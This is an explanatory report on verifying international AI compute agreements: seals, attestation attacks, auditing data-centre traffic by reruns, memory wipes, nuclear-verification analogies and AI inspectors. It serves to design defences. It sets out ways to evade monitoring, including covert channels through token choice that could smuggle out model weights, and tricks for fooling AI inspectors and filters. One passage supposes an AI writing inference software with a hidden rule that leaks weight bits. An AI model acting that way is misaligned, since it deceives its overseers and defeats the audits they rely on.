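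Once the chips leave the factory, the states need to know whether anyone has opened them. *Tamper-proof* equipment keeps intruders out, while *tamper-evident* equipment shows that somebody got in. Ansari argues that AI agreements should aim for tamper evidence, which is also the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency uses in its nuclear inspections. A tamper-evident seal needs a random feature that is very hard to copy, such as a pattern of scratches. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they attach the seal and check it against the photograph when they return.

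Inspectors have to return before a violator can finish a training run. If they came every three months, the owner of 10,000 H100s could break the seals the day after a visit and finish a month-long illegal training run about two months before the next inspection. The inspecting party would then have proof of a violation, but the model would already exist. Cameras or electronic seals that report continuously would shorten the delay in detection.

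### The attestation failures

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke attestation on current commercial hardware. Another team disclosed a new attack on Intel and AMD processors in September 2026. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies said the attack falls outside the threats their products are meant to resist because it requires physical access. The researchers say no simple software patch will fix the weakness.

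The companies' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and trusts the data centre's guards. But under a treaty, the guards work for the inspected party. A signed reply from today's hardware is therefore weak evidence unless something else, such as a sealed enclosure or an inspector in the room, shows that nobody has tampered with the machine. Chips for a treaty would need a specification that treats the owner as a potential attacker with tools and plenty of time.

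### Older, simpler chips

The published evidence supports using older chips for any component that both states have to trust. Their features are larger, laboratories have more experience with them, and their cells are easier to tell apart. On Dorschel and colleagues' similarity scale, where 1 means identical, pairs of cells averaged 0.5 on the 28 nm chip and between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips. The researchers expect cells to be even more alike in newer generations, though they had only one cell catalogue from each generation. Age doesn't fully explain the similarity, since the 90 nm chip had one identical pair and the newer 65 nm chip had none.

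Designers of equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads have chosen old processors for similar reasons. A 90 nm chip could easily add up the computation used by each job and sign the total. But Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to repeat samples of a modern AI chip's work, and a 90 nm chip would be far too slow for that. States might therefore have to choose between a monitor they can inspect and one that can check more of what the AI chip does.

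### Whether rivals could share trusted silicon

Some designers of verification schemes think that rival states will never trust the same chip. They point out that the United States and Russia failed to agree on one in decades of arms control talks, because each feared that the other's intelligence agencies would secretly add something to it. There is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic device has no hidden function.

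Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because chip companies already take apart one another's products to investigate failures and patent disputes, and earlier research suggests that careful scanning may reveal even unusual trojans. They accept that securing everything from the software down to the silicon could be slow and expensive and could force companies to disclose designs. But they think disclosure may do less harm than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the design of leading AI chips.

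The disagreement is largely about how much of the factory the attacker controls. Dorschel and colleagues say that detecting trojans is reasonably achievable if the attacker can only exchange cells, but that no practical defence exists against an attacker with no restrictions. A foundry controlled by a hostile state comes close to being an unrestricted attacker. It could change how it treats the silicon without changing the layout, and ordinary images might not show the difference. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but imaging a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult.

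The sceptics seem to be right about today's AI chips, because no published method comes close to checking a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The hopeful view is more plausible for a small monitoring chip made on an old process, under joint supervision, from cells that look different from one another.

Much of the equipment does not need shared chips. Baker and colleagues note that an inspecting party can buy its own machines from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the answers. Some schemes for auditing data centres let each state process the evidence entirely on its own chips.

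## Auditing a data centre by repeating its work

An AI data centre takes in requests and sends out answers. If the inspecting party had a reliable record of both, it could repeat some of the work and check whether the declared model gives those answers. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how two hostile states could do this without any chip that both trust. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, presents the paper as a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify the device that would sit on the data centre's cables.

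### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in the inspected party's data centre. The audit works roughly as follows:

1. An *optical splitter* on the cable copies the question and the answer. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so that some of the light crosses into the second fibre. It contains no electronics.
2. A small computer supplied by the inspecting party receives the copy, cuts the traffic into pieces and computes a digest (or *hash*) of each piece. It sends the inspecting party only the digests.
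3. A second splitter gives the inspected party a copy of every message this computer sends. The inspected party computes the digests from its own records and confirms that they match.
4. The inspected party stores the traffic, with a list of which jobs produced which pieces.
5. Later, the inspecting party picks some digests at random. The inspected party sends the matching records, the model and its settings into a sealed room inside the data centre.
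6. Computers in the room confirm that the records produce the chosen digests. They then repeat the work and check that the agreement allows it.
7. If the computers agree, a signed verdict leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it need only list the digests that passed.

The inspected party sends out the digests of its jobs before it learns which jobs the inspectors will choose. If it alters a record afterwards, the record no longer matches its digest. The inspectors can also examine old records with newer software, so a cheater's records have to pass tests that hadn't been written at the time.

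The inspecting party cannot compute the traffic from a digest, but it could guess the traffic and check whether the digest matches. Language models produce text as *tokens*, each a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each digest covered one token in a standard wrapper, the inspecting party could compute all 200,000 digests in advance and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, with one specialised chip, it could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or covering about a hundred packets with each digest.

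Storing the data that chips send out is affordable. A data centre with 100,000 busy chips would have to store an estimated 1,260 petabytes a year if it stored everything very wastefully. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

### Why this needs no jointly trusted chip

Each state relies only on its own computers, and the other state checks what comes out of them.

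| Part | Supplier | What the other side may fear | How the other side checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters | Either state | Hidden electronics | Examines samples under a microscope |
| Digest computer | Inspecting party | It leaks the traffic | Recomputes every digest |
| Relay for the digests | Inspected party | It changes them | Compares a copy of the relay's output with what went in |
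| Rerun computers | Each state, and a third party | A false verdict or a leak | Compares the verdicts before any of them leaves the room |

Without the relay, a rigged digest computer could send the right digests and still leak secrets by varying the timing or brightness of the light. The relay removes those variations by converting the light into an electrical signal and back, and sending it on according to its own schedule.

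Ordinary network traffic can also hide messages. Each packet carries some numbers that the sender may choose freely, such as a port number, so a data centre could use port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1. The device on the cable therefore overwrites these numbers with random ones. If one state alone supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each state commits to a number before it sees the other's. The device then combines the two numbers, writing 1 wherever their digits differ and 0 wherever they agree, so that neither state can control the result. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

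The reruns need powerful AI chips, which are too complicated for the inspecting party to trust fully. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer give these chips the inputs but not the inspected party's claimed answer, so that a rigged chip can't just copy it. A rigged chip could still follow the same hidden rule as the data centre's chips, which is a reason to use machines from different suppliers.

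All this assumes that data can leave only through the monitored cables, so guards and sensors have to rule out radio transmitters and extra cables. Cankaya and colleagues also mention signals sent through power lines or heat, but leave these to other researchers.

### How much cheating random audits can miss

The arithmetic for sampling chips also applies to jobs. If 300 randomly chosen jobs pass, the inspecting party can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the jobs break the rules. If 10,000 pass, that figure falls to about 0.03 per cent. The number of audits needed hardly depends on how many jobs the data centre ran, so audits can remain a small share of the work even at a very large site.

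As with the chips, the chance of detection falls from 95 to 78 per cent if the inspectors recognise only half the violations they audit. They would then need about 600 audits instead of 300 to restore the 95 per cent chance.

A small share of a large fleet can also be a lot of computing. If a state has a million chips, 0.03 per cent of their work equals the full-time output of 300 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 300 chips would take over two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ operations, but only about three months to reach 10²⁴. Because jobs differ in size, inspectors should choose them in proportion to the computing they used. If every job were equally likely to be chosen, a cheater could put its illegal work into a few very large jobs to lower the chance of being checked.

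A more serious problem is that inspectors can only choose work that left a record, and a secret training run that sends nothing over the cable produces no digest. Cankaya and colleagues have two partial answers. First, if the audited jobs would have kept the chips busy nearly all the time, they had little capacity left for secret work. Checking this requires a good estimate of how fast the chips can work. Second, a secretly trained model is of little use to its owner if neither the model nor its answers can leave the building. This requires a limit on hidden messages.

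### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

AI chips keep more digits, but the order of their additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave one model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the highest-scoring token.

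DiFR, which is short for "divergence from reference", measures how large a mismatch is. A language model gives a score to every possible next token. The software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. It generates this noise from a number called the *seed*, so inspectors who know the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. Here is an invented example of a rerun:

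| Possible next token | Model's score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| lake | 4.90 | 0.41 | 5.31 |
| river | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| piano | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |

The rerun produces "lake". If the data centre recorded "river", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. A record of "piano" would give a gap of 3.21, which is very unlikely to come from rounding. Inspectors average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the average from machines whose records they know are genuine. The tolerance is the largest average they will accept.

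Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They also tried a model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, as a cheater might do to free up chips for secret work. With 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect the subtler change of compressing only the model's working memory.

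Detection was worse when the honest machines differed from one another. For the largest model, the method could detect a slight increase in the randomness of the answers within a few thousand tokens when both sides used the same hardware and software, but it could not do so reliably when two types of Nvidia chip both counted as honest. One honest software package gave results about as far from the others as the subtler compression did, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison. States would also have to choose which hardware and software to allow. The more they allow, the wider the tolerance has to be, and the more cheating can go undetected. The researchers have not tested the method with speculative decoding, a common way to make models answer faster.

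A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for routine audits. An honest state would fail about three audits in 300, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Inspectors could use longer samples, or repeat suspicious jobs on hardware identical to the data centre's. Cankaya worries that audits will deter nobody if a state can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if a rival treats every malfunction as cheating.

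Exact repetition would avoid most of these problems. According to Cankaya and colleagues, software can already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware and working conditions stay the same. They add that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed. The inspected party would have to keep detailed logs, including which requests its chips handled together.

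### What can leak through the tolerance

If inspectors accept both "river" and "lake", the data centre can use "river" to mean 0 and "lake" to mean 1. Such choices create a covert channel, an unintended path by which information leaves a monitored system. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past a check like DiFR. An answer of 1,000 tokens could therefore carry 100 bits, or about 12 letters, and 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could send out 40 million bits a second.

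A model with one terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits long. Dividing by the speed of the channel gives the time needed to smuggle it out:

| Covert channel | Bits per second | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Faked hardware failures | About 0.01 | Roughly 20 million years |
| One bit in each of 1,000 connections a second | 1,000 | 254 years |
| A channel a thousand times faster | 1,000,000 | 93 days |
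| Choice of tokens across 200,000 chips | 40,000,000 | Under 3 days |

The last row is a worst case, in which the whole cluster works at full capacity and the cheater controls every answer. Still, it makes token choice by far the largest known leak in the scheme. Repeating the work exactly would nearly close this leak, because inspectors would no longer have to accept either word.

Slowing a channel protects only large secrets. At 1,000 bits a second, a 2,000-character description of a new training method takes 16 seconds to send. Small leaks matter most in the sealed room, where the inspecting party's computers handle the other side's weights and customer data. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits there could be serious. A rigged computer could send one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result, which would stop any verdict from leaving the room. The states would have to agree on how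 many such faults to tolerate before investigating. The room may need only three racks of equipment, so the states can guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

The scheme does not limit hidden messages going *into* the data centre, so a state could hide new data or instructions for the chips inside ordinary-looking requests.

### Why training is harder to audit

A few hundred chips can run a trained model to answer questions without exchanging much data with other chips, so inspectors can put a boundary around each group and monitor the modest traffic that crosses it. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Inspectors then have to either put the boundary around the whole cluster, where the monitored cables carry little information about the training inside, or tap the much faster links between the chips.

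Repeating training also takes more computing than repeating answers. An answer depends on the model and the question, while each step of training depends on all the steps before it. Suppose 10,000 chips train a model for 30 days and save a copy every hour. A sealed room with 100 chips needs 100 hours to repeat one hour of training, so it can repeat only seven of the 720 hours during the run. If the state cheated in 10 per cent of those 720 hours, the inspectors would have only about a 52 per cent chance of repeating at least one of the hours in which it cheated. The same 100 chips could repeat many thousands of ordinary answers a day.

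If the data centre saved its progress more often, inspectors could repeat shorter stretches, but each saved copy may take up 10 to 20 terabytes for a large model. Training methods that divide the work among groups of chips might help more, because inspectors could repeat one group's share if the groups exchange results only occasionally. The same methods would also help a state spread a secret training run over several small sites.

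A simpler rule would allow certain data centres to run finished models but not to train new ones. Inspectors could require these data centres to wipe their memory at intervals, so that a secret training run would keep losing its progress. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests of a method for proving that a wipe took place. The inspectors send a random number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough further numbers to fill its memory. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply.

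A machine that kept something else at one of those locations would have to recalculate the missing number. Amodo's processor could do about 41,000 steps of the calculation in a millisecond, and the recalculation takes at least 65,536 steps, so the reply would be late. All connected machines have to fill their memories at the same time, or a cheater could move data between them.

Based on tests with H200s, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes without disks. Including disks would raise this to about 24 hours because they write slowly, so data centres might have to keep them outside the wiped machines. The firm aims to leave less than about one gigabyte unwiped but has not yet demonstrated this. It also had to correct its first results, which ignored part of the requirement to use only numbers that take long enough to recalculate.

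### Proofs instead of reruns

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the inspected party could show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs, so the states would not need a sealed room. Cankaya treats this as a second option in case the proofs become practical.

Proving that a model produced a given token is very slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take two months. Random sampling makes this more practical, because proving 300 tokens would take about nine days on one machine, or a little over two hours on a hundred. However, frontier models are much larger, and a proof about one token may also have to cover all the text before it.

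Inspectors would also have to check what the proof system proves. The specification gap arises here too. Designers of such systems have sometimes forgotten to include a condition, and the systems then accepted proofs of false claims.

### Two pilots

Cankaya and colleagues have not built their device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. But most of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges, for example, use network taps to record trades.

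Amodo Design's pilot runs on a rack of H200s and uses DiFR to judge its reruns. Lucid Computing's test site uses servers with H100s. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, from Lucid, explains that the monitoring equipment there runs alongside a research institute's real jobs. The institute plans its *red team*'s attacks, and Lucid does not review the plan in advance. Rules for publishing the results must be in place before testing begins.

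Neither firm reported results when it described its pilot. Even small pilots like these can show whether reruns match and whether the taps keep up with the traffic.

### Problems an AI could work on

Several of the missing parts are engineering problems with fairly clear goals. Cankaya lists the first and fifth in the table as open, and the last two come from Baker and colleagues.

| Problem | What an AI could deliver | How people could check it |
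|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden messages from packet headers, using fixed circuits with no software | A circuit, and a proof that every free number comes from the agreed random ones | Each state runs its own proof checker and compares the device's output with the agreed numbers |
| Making models repeat their work exactly | Software for each type of AI chip | Repeat many jobs under different loads and compare every bit |
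| Wiping memory faster | A new calculation, and a proof of how much work a cheater must do | Check the proof and time the fastest available processors |
| Making zero-knowledge proofs cheaper | A new proof system, and a proof that false claims practically never pass | Check the second proof and measure the cost |
| Copying light from the fastest links between chips | A splitter and receiver design | Count errors in a laboratory and on a working cluster |
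| Finding code and data built to fool a partial rerun | A detection program | Pay rival teams to get past it |
| Deciding from the traffic between chips whether they did only the declared job | An analysis program | Run secret jobs on a test cluster and count how many it finds |

Exact repetition looks like the best place to start. It would reduce false alarms and nearly close the largest covert channel, and anyone can check whether two files are identical. If the software fails to repeat a rare job, the inspectors will notice a mismatch and investigate.

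A perfect match shows only that the same program ran twice. Suppose an AI writes the software that runs a model and adds a rule that hides a few bits of the weights in the answer whenever a question contains a certain phrase. The rerun follows the same rule and gives the same answer, so the data centre passes the audit. Engineers from both states therefore have to read the software, or obtain a proof that it does only the declared calculation, before they put it on the approved list.

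The last two problems are harder to check, because the program has to detect tricks that its examiners may not have thought of. The states could keep having new teams and AI systems try to fool it, and run any improved version on the stored records of earlier jobs.

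## Inspection instruments and AI inspectors

An agreement on AI might need a large AI model to read code and logs for signs of cheating, but nobody can understand such a model as completely as an engineer can understand an optical splitter. The best examples of instruments that people can understand completely come from nuclear arms control, where researchers have worked for decades on the similar problem of confirming a fact about a secret object without revealing the object.

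### Measuring a secret object

Past nuclear treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, negotiators had not dealt with inspecting the warheads themselves, partly because this might expose classified information. If a future treaty requires states to dismantle stored warheads, inspectors will need to confirm that each one is real and not a dummy. A detector can record the radiation a warhead gives off, but a full recording reveals the amount and arrangement of the nuclear material, which every nuclear state keeps secret.

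An *information barrier* is equipment that measures something secret and reveals only an agreed answer, such as a green light for a real warhead and a red light for anything else. The warhead's owner fears the equipment will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears a hidden switch can turn the light green. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton researcher, says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that an owner who builds the machine and controls the room can make one that "always gives you a green light".

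Some information barriers test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a *template*, a recording from a warhead that the inspector has good reason to think is real, such as one taken from a deployed missile. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed prototypes going back to the late 1980s. Most of the designers wanted simplicity, but few achieved it. One system used five computers, and another ran a version of Windows XP.

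### A total that stays the same

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to avoid recording the secret at all. Their protocol uses *bubble detectors*, glass tubes of gel containing tiny liquid droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a second exposure adds to the first. The tubes contain no electronics that anyone could rig.

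With one trusted reference warhead and one object to test, an inspection works roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a total, say 1,000 bubbles. This is the number that the neutron beam would produce in an empty detector with nothing in the way.
2. The owner privately preloads two sets of detectors with the *complement* of the count he expects from a genuine warhead. If a detector would gain 400 bubbles behind the warhead, he preloads it with 600.
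3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object.
4. The beam passes through each object into its detectors, and both sides count the bubbles.

Here is an invented example with three detectors in each set:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preload | 600 | 300 | 450 |
| Bubbles added behind a genuine warhead | 400 | 700 | 550 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
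| Bubbles added behind a dummy | 550 | 700 | 550 |
| Total for the dummy | 1,150 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees only totals she could have predicted before she arrived.

The owner could try to disguise the dummy with false preloads of 450, 300 and 450, which would bring all its totals to 1,000. But if the inspector puts that set behind the reference warhead, detector A will show 850. The owner has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing her choice once and a 1 in 32 chance of guessing it five times in a row. This fits the 95 per cent confidence that Glaser and Goldston (2015) give for five rounds.

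Neutrons arrive at random, so a count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, its square root. The dummy's total of 1,150 differs from the agreed figure by 150, nearly five times the usual variation. With an agreed total of only 100, the dummy would show 115 and the usual variation would be 10, so the inspector couldn't be sure the difference wasn't due to chance.

The variation could also reveal the secret. Suppose the owner put exactly 600 bubbles in detector A every time. Only the 400 from the warhead would vary, by about 20, and an inspector who repeated the measurement often enough could infer the 400 from the size of that variation. The owner therefore has to create the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies. The total then varies by about 32 however it is divided between preload and warhead.

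These protections apply only to an owner who follows the rules. A total of 850 or 1,150 reveals something about how the dummy and the warhead differ, which gives the owner another reason not to cheat.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of the method on 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood, with seven detectors and an agreed total of about 1,200. When the cubes matched the reference pattern, the totals varied about as much as chance predicts. The detectors clearly exposed three altered patterns, made by reversing the cubes, adding a steel one or removing one. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, because chance alone would produce a difference that large 1.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest a stricter test or more repetitions for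 changes of that size.

They also worked out the odds for larger inspections. Suppose there are ten objects, including the reference warhead, and the test misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time. The owner's best strategy is to present nine dummies with nine matching preloads. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the one honest preload goes to the reference warhead. If it doesn't, the test still has a 10 per cent chance of missing the mismatch, so the owner succeeds 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 per cent of the time. Repeating the test lowers this figure.

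The experiment used a single beam energy, a single angle and no nuclear material. It also relied on the inspector having no chance to measure the slight radioactivity that neutrons leave in the detectors, which could give clues to the preload.

### An inspection computer from the 1980s

Kütt and Glaser kept the information barrier but built it from electronics that both sides could examine. Their prototype is an Apple IIe home computer with a 6502 processor, a 1970s design with about 4,200 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Kütt told Princeton Engineering that "scientists can literally check every transistor in the circuit". The processor is also too weak to run much hidden software, and its designers are very unlikely to have sabotaged it for use in warhead inspections forty years later.

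The computer sorts gamma rays from the object into 12 energy bands and compares the count in each band, *M*, with the template's count, *T*. It adds up

(M − T)² / T

over all the bands and accepts the object if the sum is below an agreed limit. Suppose there are only three bands and the template is 100, 60 and 40. A genuine object that measures 104, 57 and 39 scores 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.34. A dummy that measures 80, 60 and 60 scores 4 + 0 + 10 = 14. With a limit of 9, the genuine object passes and the dummy fails. Anyone can repeat this calculation on paper. In tests with small radioactive sources, the prototype could detect subtle differences within two or three minutes.

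Unlike the bubble detectors, this instrument has to store the template. Glaser and his co-authors published the 12 numbers for a plain ball of plutonium, but note that a state would usually treat the same numbers for a warhead as highly sensitive. The states would also have to examine or replace the prototype's ready-made power supply and the commercial chip that digitises the detector's signal. Inspectors would still have to open sample chips, because somebody could put a modern chip in an old package.

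No state appears to have used any of these instruments under a treaty. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that about thirty years of research had produced no information barrier that satisfied both owners and inspectors. Later work includes software for tracking warheads through encrypted records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a simulated run of a prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs. Simplicity answers some technical objections, but it has not been enough to get an instrument adopted.

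The bubble detectors are still a good model for what states might ask of an AI designer. Researchers had worked on warhead inspection for over twenty years before anyone published the preloading idea, yet anyone who can add can follow most of it. An AI might find similarly simple ways to take measurements in a data centre. States could require any design to run on a few thousand transistors and use arithmetic that a person can repeat.

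### A model that reads and forgets

A bubble detector can show that two objects match, but it can't determine whether a training program breaks a rule. A human inspector could read the program and decide, but would leave the AI company knowing its secrets. An *AI inspector* would be an AI system that reads the confidential material, reports on compliance and then loses its memory of what it read.

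Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe how a model could act as such an intermediary between parties that distrust each other. For two states, the procedure might look like this:

1. The states agree on a model, the exact question, the kind of data it may read and the permitted answers, such as YES and NO.
2. They load the model into a sealed environment with no other connections. Each state confirms the digests of the weights and the question.
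3. The inspected party supplies its code or logs in encrypted form.
4. The model reads them. A separate, simple program lets its answer out only if the answer is on the permitted list.
5. The operators cut the power, which clears the memory.

Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. An AI model reads the company's code and database, and the regulator learns only YES or NO. Cryptographic methods can also keep both sides' data private, but only during a precisely defined calculation, and nobody can turn "unsafely" into one. These methods also take a lot of computation when the calculation is large. The researchers concede that their method gives weaker guarantees, because it relies on how the model and its environment behave rather than on a mathematical proof.

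Scher and Thiergart propose a more active version, an "evaluations bot" that both states build and trust. It would have direct access to a model's weights and could experiment on the model and retrain it, for instance to test whether the model has a dangerous ability. Neither state would let a rival's engineers do this. In November 2024 they judged the idea moderately feasible within one to four years, provided that AI systems became competent, trustworthy and hard to trick. They also warned that models capable enough for some of the work may not be trustworthy.

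They also propose a simpler tool, a small AI filter that reads the requests to a deployed model and its answers, and marks each as permitted or not. They think it would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of running the model. The filter could miss most forbidden requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many. If it caught only 5 per cent of them, it would have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 such requests. This assumes that the chance of catching one request doesn't depend on whether others were caught, which would be false if an operator found a wording that the filter misses and used it every time.

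### What people can check

| Part of the inspection | How people can check it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Compare the digest of its weights with the agreed one | Why it gives a particular answer |
| The question | Read it | How the model interprets a borderline case |
| The data | Match them with digests recorded earlier | Whether other records exist elsewhere |
| The answer | Examine the program that limits it to YES or NO | Whether it is right |
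| The erasure | Watch the operators cut the power and test the memory | Whether anything leaked before then |

The size of the answer limits what the model can leak through it, however capable or dishonest the model is. A YES or NO carries at most one bit, so one answer a day for a year carries at most 365 bits, or about 45 letters, far too little for a model's weights. But twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility among a million, so the inspected party needs some control over what the model may ask. As with the digests in a data-centre audit, the answers also have to leave on a fixed schedule.

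Longer answers are much riskier. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working system on an Nvidia H100, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer questions about private documents. On one of the three tasks, hostile questions made the unprotected models reveal sensitive details in 57 to 100 per cent of attempts. The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check and reword the answers. Word-for-word leaks on that task fell to about 1 per cent, and the models still answered ordinary questions almost as well as before.

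That rate could be acceptable for a business but is too high for rival states. An inspecting party that asked 100 hostile questions, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, would have a 63 per cent chance of learning at least one secret. The true rate may be higher, because Duddu and He counted only the sensitive details that an automatic tool had marked beforehand. They assume that everyone trusts the hardware's manufacturer, and they do not cover side-channel attacks, such as timing or power measurements. A treaty would therefore need a jointly guarded room as well as the chip's own protections.

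The order in which a model opens files can reveal what it is looking for. Duddu and He had their model read every record in turn, which cut an observer's success in guessing the relevant record from 63 to 5 per cent. At about two seconds a record, one chip would need more than two days to answer a single question from an archive of 100,000 records, and they consider the method impractical for larger archives.

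None of these checks shows that the answer is right. The states can estimate how often an AI inspector errs by giving it cases they already understand. As with audited jobs, a perfect score on 300 planted violations would suggest that it misses less than about 1 per cent of similar violations, but a cheater will look for a violation that is unlike them.

If both states hold a copy of the model, the inspected state may also be able to test many rewritten versions of its forbidden program on its own copy and submit one that passes. If each version has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, the state has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding one that works within 50,000 attempts. Shumailov and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that open models are easier to attest but that their openness helps attackers prepare.

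The states could make it harder to practice fooling an AI inspector by fixing the data first and then choosing at random among several models, although a trick that fools one model may fool the others. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspecting party could keep its filter secret and let the inspected party confirm only that the filter returns very little information. The inspected party could then no longer check what the filter looks for. The filter might report whether a site has more than 50,000 chips instead of whether a request is forbidden.

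As with flaws in a design, an accusation is easier to check than a clean report. If the model answers YES, it could also give the number of the suspicious file, and a small joint team could then read only that file. Identifying one file in a million takes 20 bits. If the model answers NO, people would have to repeat the whole search or rely on the model's record in tests.

Some questions don't need the model's judgement. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, to check solutions to a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. It was right only 35 per cent of the time and recognised just 14 per cent of the correct solutions. Newer models would surely do better, but even this one was more likely to write a correct program for the task than to do the task correctly. People can read and test such a program before giving it access to any secrets. States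 should probably ask an AI for a program wherever they can specify the rule exactly, and use an AI inspector only for the remaining questions.

### AI lie detectors

Advocates of a negotiated slowdown have called for research on private AI auditing of this kind and on AI lie detectors. A reliable lie detector would make staff interviews much more useful for finding a secret project that left no trace in any declared data centre.

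A lie detector would have to be very accurate. Suppose inspectors interview 1,000 employees at a site where ten know about a secret training run and lie about it, and the detector flags 80 per cent of liars and 5 per cent of honest people (invented figures). It would flag about 58 people, only eight of whom lied. At an honest site it would flag about 50, and chance alone would often change that number by seven or more, so the inspectors couldn't tell from the totals which site had the secret run. They could use the flags to decide whom to interview again, but most of those people would be innocent.

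Testing such a detector is also harder than testing a model that reads code. Experimenters can plant a violation in a program, but a volunteer who lies in a laboratory risks much less than an engineer hiding a state secret. A government that obtained the detector could train its staff to beat it. It could also use the detector on journalists, officials or political opponents, a danger that a bubble detector doesn't pose. Even in a treaty interview, an employee's reaction could reveal a military secret unrelated to AI limits. The states would have to agree on the questions in advance and erase the recordings, but neither measure would stop domestic misuse.

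### Better detection and unwanted inference

The August 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks also argues that AI makes the conflict between detection and secrecy harder to resolve. A program that is better at finding illegal training in records is also better at finding other information in them. Regular reports of chip use could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, and gaps in the reports could show how often its machines fail. Analysts could combine the reports with power use, satellite images, job advertisements and publications to estimate when the next model will be ready. They could also store the reports and examine them again with better AI in five years.

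If states cut back the reports to protect their secrets, more doubt about compliance remains, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which may start the cycle again. In the 1963 test-ban talks, inspections also offered both reassurance and a chance to spy. The article proposes a design requirement it calls *filterability*. Monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to confirm what the other side collected, kept and passed on. According to the article, it is still a conjecture that this can work against a determined state.

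One possible reply is that better analysis cannot extract information that a report never contained. Suppose a laboratory's monthly computing totals are 2, 2, 9, 9 and 2 units and the limit is 10. Anyone who sees the totals can tell when the big project ran. If the laboratory reports only that it stayed below the limit, the report is the same every month. An inspecting party that already expected a pass 99 per cent of the time learns an average of about 0.08 bits from each report, and no future AI can extract more. The bubble detectors protect a warhead in much the same way, by showing the total that everyone expected.

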